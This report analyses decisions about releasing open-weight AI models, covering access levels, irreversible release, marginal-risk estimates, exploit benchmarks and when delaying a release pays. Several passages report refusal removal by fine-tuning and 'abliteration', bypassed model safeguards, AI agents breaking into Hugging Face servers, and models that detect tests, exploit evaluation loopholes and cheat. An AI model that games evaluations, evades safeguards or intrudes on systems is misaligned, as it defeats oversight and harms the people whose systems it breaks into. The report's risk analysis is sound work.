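# Deciding on the release of open foundation models when capabilities and risks keep changing

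## What is decided when model weights are released?

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a large, broad set of data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants run on such models. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine which output the model gives for an input. Anyone who has the weights and a modest amount of code to run them has the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or put them on the internet for anyone to copy. A model whose weights are released for copying is called an open-weight model or, in the US government's term, an open foundation model.

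Weights are ordinary files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two models that the company published in August 2025. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters (here, weights) in a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which people who download it don't have to pay for.

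The holder of the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than the original training took. A hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model on patient records without sending those records to anyone. Someone else can fine-tune the same model to remove the refusals that its developer trained into it.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though companies often blur the distinction. In ordinary software, the source code is what people inspect and edit, but a foundation model has no obvious equivalent. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and leaves open whether the dataset should count as the "source" of the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies software licences, set requirements for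 the label in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. A developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the model. The data themselves can stay private, as BigDATAwire (2024) pointed out when the definition appeared.

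OpenAI's two models do not meet this standard. Their licence is permissive, but OpenAI discloses little about the training data beyond its scale (trillions of word fragments), its emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, and the use of a filter for hazardous material. Such limited disclosure is now common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Among the most-downloaded models, those with published training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and just under 40% in 2025, while the share for those with no disclosure rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. The open-source label also matters legally, because an open-source licence may exempt a model from some reporting and oversight duties under the EU's AI Act (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

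### From closed to fully open

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of release. An API (fourth row below) lets a customer's software send queries to a model on the developer's servers.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What the developer keeps | Example, as first released |
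|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most, read an announcement | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Use each version as the developer opens it | The decision about the next step | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted access | Enter prompts and read the outputs | Weights, usage records, power to cut users off | Midjourney |
| API access | Build software on the model, sometimes fine-tune it | The same, plus limits on volume | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
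| Downloadable | Run, alter and copy the model | Some components, such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and study or rebuild it from data and code | No component | BigScience's BLOOM |

Staged release is the only item in this list that is a timetable rather than a kind of access. A developer could stage a move between any two of the other five.

Gating means screening users or making them accept conditions before they get access. It is a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) treats gated and ungated downloads as separate levels of access, which probably overstates how much gating protects the weights. Solaiman warns that an approved user can send the weights to someone else, and that the developer can't fully track such sharing. She cites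 the leak of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered on its own servers in 2022, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. She still considers gating useful as a barrier, which seems right, but a developer who offers a gated download should plan as if the weights were public.

Some people who can download a model's weights cannot afford the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes availability from accessibility. To run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even with its weights stored at reduced precision, a user needs at least eight high-end GPUs, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more before servers. This keeps casual users out for a while, but the developer does not control the cost, and other people work to lower it. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who compress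 and repackage other developers' models so that they run on cheaper hardware. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025.

### Why a developer cannot recall a download

At every level of access up to an API, the developer can still cut off a user, patch the model, add a filter or shut the service down. It loses these controls once the weights are on other people's machines, which is why *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls the release irreversible.

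A developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall them. It can ask Hugging Face to take down the official page, which stops new downloads from there, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on directly to one another. The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants the old behaviour has a reason not to. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a downloaded model might run: on a user's own hardware, on rented general-purpose servers, or with a company that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer cannot see how the model is used in any of them. It could arrange some monitoring with the specialised hosts, because they know which models they are running, but it cannot observe a model on private hardware.

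OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later. In a post of 16 April that Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had missed a required step, toxicity testing. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model in those hours and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. After the withdrawal, the commercial host OctoAI still invited readers of its post *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* to try the model on its servers. The episode is evidence of how fast copies spread, but not of harm, since the model might well have passed the test it skipped.

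A developer can easily widen access to a closed model later. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019 and published it months later, and it moved its image generator DALL·E 2 from hosted access to an API after seven months. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot close the model again. Closed weights can also escape a developer's control by leaking, but a leak is a security failure that the developer can work to prevent, whereas publishing the weights always means giving up control of them.

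Irreversibility also has a benefit that is often missing from discussions of risk. A scientist or business that has downloaded a model keeps a fixed version that no supplier can change or take away. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat experiments that relied on them.

### Who decides

Both the developer and the companies that adopt the model make decisions about a release. The developer decides first. OpenAI chose which weights to publish, under which licence and after which tests. Its commercial products are systems that combine a model with filters, an interface and usage records, but it published only the model. A company that adopts an open-weight model therefore has to decide which safeguards to rebuild, and OpenAI tells adopters that some of them will need to rebuild safeguards.

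Hosting platforms decide which models to list and which to remove. Hugging Face hosts over two million models, so its rules matter, but developers can release models without it. Mistral, a French company, published its first model by posting a link to a file-sharing network, as 404 Media reported in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*.

Governments can restrict releases, attach conditions to them or exempt them from rules, and companies lobby to influence that choice. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, replied within days. He doubted that open weights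 make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

Individuals who publish modified versions of a model also make release decisions, and these are just as hard to reverse as the original developer's. They are the decision-makers most easily overlooked. In the sample of most-downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues examined, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of users with no affiliation rose from about 17% to 39%. Downloads are only a proxy for use, and many of these are of small image tools and text classifiers that raise no concern. Still, some individuals publish exactly what a developer tried to prevent. For example, "abliteration" removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", though the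 results may well include many variants of the same few models.

### The question NTIA asked

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. In section 4.6 he directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on powerful foundation models with widely available weights, and to report back with recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, took on the task and published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024. The order used "dual-use" for a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The agency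 received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, and drew on them for a final report later that year.

Most of NTIA's request concerns the present, including what the risks and benefits are, which safeguards work, and what hosting services should do. In Question 8, NTIA asked how governments, companies and individuals can make "decisions or plans today about open foundation models that will be useful in the ...", given changing technology and "unforeseen risks and benefits".

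NTIA added three parts. In part (a), it asked how to balance innovation, competition and security. These goals may conflict, because a release that lets small firms compete with large ones also makes the model available to people who might misuse it. Part (b) concerned the executive order's cutoff of 10^26 computing operations in training, which identified the models that deserved attention and which the Secretary of Commerce could adjust. NTIA asked whether the amount of computation would remain a useful measure of risk in the long term, particularly for open weights. In part (c), it asked whether there are more robust measures of risk that would last, and whether officials should also look at models outside the dual-use definition.

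Question 8 combines two kinds of uncertainty about risk. *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (2024), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's comment to NTIA, separates them into identified and emergent risks. Identified risks are specific dangers that people have recognised and studied, though not necessarily solved, such as bias, child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Their size is still uncertain. Emergent risks come from capabilities that are still developing and poorly understood, so they may be unknown at the time of the decision. The group argued that release makes both kinds harder to handle, because the developer can no longer revoke, restrict or monitor access when a new risk is discovered.

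A developer can test for an identified risk before release. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned private copies of its larger 2025 open-weight model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and in cybersecurity. Its internal safety group concluded that even these copies stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. One can dispute the test or the threshold, but the exercise reduces uncertainty about the risks it covers. A developer can't run such a test for a risk nobody has identified. The defence is then mostly to notice the problem early and respond, and a developer that has released its weights has given up much of its power to respond. But release also lets many more people look for problems, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny has repeatedly revealed problems in digital technology that the developers had missed.

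The line between the two kinds also moves. In March 2024 the working group gave agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, as an example of an emergent risk. That risk has had a documented case since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The same incident showed a benefit of open weights that few people would have predicted. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

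On this view, parts (b) and (c) of the question differ more than they appear to. A direct measure of risk, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, works only for a danger that someone has already identified. Training compute is a much cruder measure. The working group noted that Stable Diffusion 2 needed far less compute than many language models and still carried risks worth attention. But an official can apply a compute cutoff without knowing what the harm will be.

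## How is the extra risk of a release measured, and how soon does the estimate age?

To judge a release, a developer has to estimate what people could do with the weights that they couldn't already do without them. For example, an open-weight model may give accurate answers about dangerous pathogens, but some of that information is already available from textbooks and search engines. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference the marginal risk, which is R(with the release) − R(without it) for one kind of misuse at a time. Nobody ever observes both terms, since a developer has to forecast the first before the release and can only guess at the second afterwards.

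The second term also depends on which alternative the developer compares the release with. This could be the world as it stands, or one in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues allow both, but warn analysts not to assume that an API is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

### The six steps, applied to software exploits

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst (1) identifies the threat, (2) describes the risk that exists without open models, (3) describes the defences that exist without them, (4) gathers evidence that open models add risk, (5) judges how easily people can defend against the added risk, and (6) states the uncertainties and assumptions. In February 2024 they applied these steps to automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws in other software)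 and rated the added risk as low. Applying the same steps to the evidence of late 2026 gives a different result.

Identifying the threat means saying who would do what, and with what resources. The 2024 analysis by Kapoor and colleagues covered individual hackers, small groups and states, all looking for flaws. But an attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and the same analysis complains that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. A narrower threat is an attack on web browser users who haven't yet received a security fix. When the browser's maker publishes the code of the fix, an attacker can study it, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack those users before they get the update. Security researchers call the time between the published fix and the update the patch gap.

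Much of this risk existed before open models. The patch gap was already a known weakness, and attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to cover them all. The existing defences (the third step) include layered security, so that one flaw doesn't expose the whole system, and bounties for outsiders who report flaws. The obvious defence against the patch gap is to get updates to users fast.

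The answer to the fourth step has changed most. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. By October 2026 there was experimental evidence on the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working exploits against six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim only has to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal saved passwords.

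A model's abilities add risk only if earlier tools couldn't do the same things as cheaply. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) provides part of that comparison. Anthropic published it and sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so readers should keep that in mind when weighing its conclusions. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the figures. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from Anthropic's own exploit benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. On ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so in 56.

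The size of the added risk depends on what the release is compared with. GLM-5.3 had an ability that GLM-5.2 lacked. It could do hardly anything that Mythos Preview couldn't, but it was available to far more people, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

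In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues were fairly optimistic about how easily people could defend against this. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain malware. That view has more support now that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But somebody has to fix each flaw, and each published fix can open another patch gap, which software makers can shorten but probably can't eliminate.

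The last step, writing down the assumptions, lets a reader in 2026 see which parts of the 2024 verdict to recheck. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The access assumption still holds, by a margin of some months. The assumption about the balance looks doubtful for the patch gap. An updated version would need its own assumptions, chiefly that results from controlled tests carry over to real attacks.

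The method can also reveal considerable added risk, as Kapoor and colleagues found in the same 2024 paper for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned open model lets non-experts produce them of a specific person, and many image models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on threats from phishing to biological weapons. They found the analysis in six too incomplete to show that open models raise the risk to society, though they didn't call those studies wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

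Even a complete analysis doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method has no way to weigh added risk against benefits, doesn't account for the downsides of withholding a model, and can't cover dangers that nobody has identified.

### What OpenAI measured before it released gpt-oss

A developer needs numbers for the fourth step. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produced them for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models.

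Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. On one of their own biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a private copy that OpenAI had trained for harmful ability beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

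OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers then played that attacker by training the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They also trained it to be skilled in biology and cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because they thought the model was far from the worrying level.

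OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model, o3. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A retrained gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below High as well. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it.

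| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological threat | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Better by a statistically significant margin |
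| Four tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

The retrained model was generally the most capable open model tested in biology. Wallace and colleagues still call the marginal risk minimal, partly because another open model scored at or near the level of the released version, before any harmful training, on most tests. They concede that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

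The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model failed mostly for reasons unrelated to security, such as misjudging time limits, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat, but the team estimates that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per puzzle. That might be feasible for a rich attacker searching public code offline, but it would probably deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

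These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, though the company also considers safeguards and threat models.

The estimate is biased in both directions. The team didn't give the rival open models any harmful training, so it underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added to them. The comparison with the closed model o3 understates the effect of an open release, because the o3 in the biology tests had no refusals, whereas a real attacker has to get past refusals and may lose the account. The team also admits that it used little training data and simple tools, and that some of its error margins were several points wide. For August 2025, it seems fair to call the extra risk "small", but "minimal" is harder to defend, given the lead in troubleshooting.

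### Why the estimate ages

OpenAI's comparison started to go out of date before it was finished. The SecureBio tests did not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because both models were released after that analysis was complete.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, shows the later movement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its findings on open releases, and the scores below come from the data behind its May 2026 update.

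| Model | Released | Weights | ECI score (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | 147.3 (144.2–154.3) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |
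| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Closed | 159.4 (155.8–167.5) |

Kimi K2.5, an open model, matched o3 on the ECI less than six months after OpenAI released gpt-oss. The ECI measures general ability, so this doesn't prove that K2.5 knows as much biology as o3. But o3 had been used to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed service, and an open model now had roughly the same general ability.

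An estimate like OpenAI's can become too high or too low. Each stronger rival, open or closed, reduces the risk that gpt-oss adds, because an attacker would rather use the rival. By now gpt-oss probably adds very little. Other changes let people do more with weights they downloaded long ago.

Falling costs are one reason a risk estimate ages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, compares prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. If an attack needed 367 attempts, as in OpenAI's estimate, and each attempt cost as much as one of these tasks, the total cost would fall from about $4,600 to about $100. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough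 for a consumer graphics card match frontier models' performance within a year or less. Cheaper training would also undermine OpenAI's assumption that the attacker couldn't build a model from scratch.

Later fine-tuning and better tools can have the same effect. Wallace and colleagues list improvements that they didn't try, such as software that helps a model keep track of a long task and hand parts of it to other copies of itself. gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was poorly organised, so such software might help it without any change to the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, for example, makes misuse more practical if its safeguards fail, and that fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. It therefore recommends "delta evaluation triggers", events after which a developer has to measure the difference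 again.

New defences bring the estimate back down. Project Glasswing, for example, is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit flaws that the programme's participants found and fixed, provided the fixes reached users.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. According to the same framework, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks in some of these tests and broke its instructions in others. A score obtained by cheating may overstate a model's skill at the task. The cheating may also be a warning about the model's behaviour, which a comparison of scores doesn't capture.

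### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap is how far, in time, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It gives a rough idea of how soon such comparisons go out of date. If the gap is six months, downloadable models will probably have an ability that only closed models have today in six months' time. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Epoch AI and AISI use similar methods to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. They take a leading open model's score and find when closed models first reached it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies this method to a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) built for cybersecurity.

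| Published | Source | Abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months (8 points) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no single trend. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months, which applied to open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's general gap grew slightly over a similar period. The two July figures concern GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for that attack. It puts less weight on the longer simulations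 because it has fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders that a real network might have.

AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came out the month after that warning. It nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, about four months after Anthropic had announced that model, but on Barry's broader index it was level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. A developer could accurately quote the ExploitBench result to argue that a release adds little risk because the ability already exists elsewhere, or quote the index to show that open models are far behind. This is a good reason to choose the tests before seeing the scores.

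### Kimi K3 and a baseline that moved twice in a summer

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims frontier performance in coding, office work and reasoning. The company first offered the model through an API and then published the weights on 27 July, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports. On popular benchmarks it scored close to top closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

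For a developer who finished an OpenAI-style study early that month, the strongest open rival on cybersecurity would have been GLM-5.2. When it came out, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model in that field, though well below the strongest closed American ones. CAISI and AISI then tested K3 together. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. GLM-5.3, which leads the open models on Barry's index, followed in August. If the developer planned to release in September, its cybersecurity baseline would have been replaced twice by then, and its own model, though unchanged, would have looked safer against each new baseline.

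K3 also shows that a baseline can move much further in one field than in another. The model came near the closed frontier on general benchmarks but stayed well behind in cybersecurity and mathematics. A developer therefore has to check, for each threat, whether an equally good open model already exists.

The extra risk of a release also has to be estimated for each kind of user. K3's weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and running them requires a powerful server with many GPUs. An attacker who wants to run a model privately on one good GPU can't use K3, but a smaller, weaker model that fits on the machine might still add to what that attacker can do.

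Closed models may contribute to some of the movement. White House officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot had not publicly responded to it when it published the weights. The Decoder notes that K3's uneven results would be consistent with distillation. If the accusation is true, a company that offers a closed model through an API is also helping, against its will, to raise the open baseline.

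### The objection that the baseline keeps rising

A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can find little extra risk each time while the total risk grows. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach high or critical levels of risk "even without any clear step change improvements".

The reply is that a developer controls only its own release and has to take other companies' releases as given, even though they affect whether it gains anything by waiting. If it withholds a model that adds almost nothing to what is already available, the public loses the benefits and an attacker uses a rival's model instead.

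The two positions are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose one kind of misuse causes losses of $100 million a year. Five developers publish models one after another, each slightly stronger than the last, and each release raises yearly losses by $4 million. All five follow the same rule, which permits any release that adds less than $5 million.

| Release | Yearly losses before | Added | Yearly losses after |
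|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $4 million | $104 million |
| Second | $104 million | $4 million | $108 million |
| Third | $108 million | $4 million | $112 million |
| Fourth | $112 million | $4 million | $116 million |
| Fifth | $116 million | $4 million | $120 million |

Suppose the fourth developer will publish its stronger model three months after the third developer's planned release, regardless of what the third does. By holding back, the third developer would prevent losses of $4 million a year for a quarter of a year, or $1 million. Its managers can truthfully say that their decision hardly matters. A critic can also truthfully say that five permitted releases raised losses by $20 million a year, and that the third release would have broken a limit of $110 million if society had set one. Both can be right because the managers are judging one decision, while the critic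 is judging a rule that everyone follows.

The managers' figure assumes that the other developers will release their models whatever happens. If the fourth developer builds on the third's weights, or cites them to justify its own release, then holding back would prevent more than $1 million in harm. Open-weight developers routinely fine-tune one another's models, and OpenAI cited three rivals' models when it explained why gpt-oss added little. The reply is sound for a developer whose competitors would release anyway, but weaker for one whose competitors follow its example.

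Measurement error makes the drift harder to notice. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the leading open models in the ECI table above rose from 145.8 to 146.5, 148.2 and 151.6. Each step is smaller than the uncertainty range of a single score, which is about ten points wide. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor might have reported "no clear difference" three times, during a total rise of almost six points. (Some of the uncertainty is probably common to all the scores, so the differences may be firmer than the ranges suggest.)

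Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave added harm more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. That limit could instead be a reason to give more weight to the absolute level of harm, since the maker of a closed model can still intervene if the total turns out to be too high, but nobody can with open weights.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases precautions on a model's distance from the closed frontier and reserves the most intensive evaluation for open releases that exceed it. This rule also has the weakness of a moving baseline, because closed models keep improving. GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months on Barry's index and could still break into Firefox for $1,000. A developer could guard against the drift fairly easily by publishing two comparisons, one with the best models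 available now to show what its own release adds, and one with a fixed set of models from an earlier date to show how far the series of releases has advanced.

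## When is it worth waiting before a release that cannot be undone?

A developer can use an estimate of extra risk to judge whether a release will probably do more good than harm, but it still has to decide when to release. Even if a model is worth publishing today, waiting six months may be better, because the developer could use that time to find out whether the model is dangerous, and it cannot take the weights back once they are public.

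Economists studied this problem for land and forests long before it arose with AI models. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The government could keep the forest and still build the road later, but it couldn't get the old forest back after building the road. Planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average miss this difference, and Henry proved that they choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

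The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with invented figures for a forest that could become farmland. The owner keeps the forest for one period and learns what it is worth. If it is valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total, and clearing it at that point yields 140. If it is ordinary, clearing it still yields 140, but keeping it yields only 60. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 if the forest is valuable and 140 if it is ordinary, while an owner who commits to preserving it forever gets only 60 if it is ordinary and the same 320 if it is valuable.

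Economists call this gain from keeping a choice open until more is known option value, or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker expects to learn from the delay while the decision is still open. A pause during which nobody studies the model therefore delays the benefits of release and has no option value.

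Irreversible acts are not wrong in general. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an act, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes this passage to rebut a critic.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can publish the weights today or after a six-month review. The figures below are illustrative and could be in millions of dollars.

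| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit lost during the delay | 2 |
| B | Benefit from the review date onwards | 20 |
| H | Harm if the model proves dangerous | 400 |
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 1% |
| s | Chance that the review detects the danger | 1 (certain) |
| q | Chance that a rival releases an equal model by the review date | 0 |

If the developer releases today, it gets both benefits but takes a 1% chance of the harm. The expected value is b + B − p × H, or 2 + 20 − 4 = 18. The usual test is only whether the expected value is positive, so by that test the developer should release.

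A developer that waits gives up b. In 99 cases out of 100 the model is safe, and the developer publishes it and gains 20. In the remaining case the review finds the danger, and the developer withholds the model and gains nothing. The average gain is 19.8, so waiting is better than releasing immediately, even though an immediate release would also be well worth making.

The general rule follows from one observation. Whenever the review stops a dangerous model, the world avoids H and forgoes B, a gain of H − B. The chance of this is p × s. The gain disappears if a rival has already published an equal model, because the same benefit and the same harm then arrive anyway, so the gain has to be multiplied by 1 − q. Waiting wins if

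(1 − q) × p × s × (H − B) > b

With the assumed figures, the left side is 0.01 × 380 = 3.8, which exceeds 2, so the developer should wait. If the review would catch only half of dangerous models (s = 0.5), the left side falls to 1.9 and the developer should release today. A 50% chance that a rival releases an equivalent model (q = 0.5) has the same effect.

With the other figures unchanged, immediate release has a positive expected value as long as p is below 5.5%, but waiting has a higher expected value once p exceeds about 0.53%. The developer should therefore hold a model back for the review if p falls anywhere in the wide range between those two values, even though the model looks worth releasing today.

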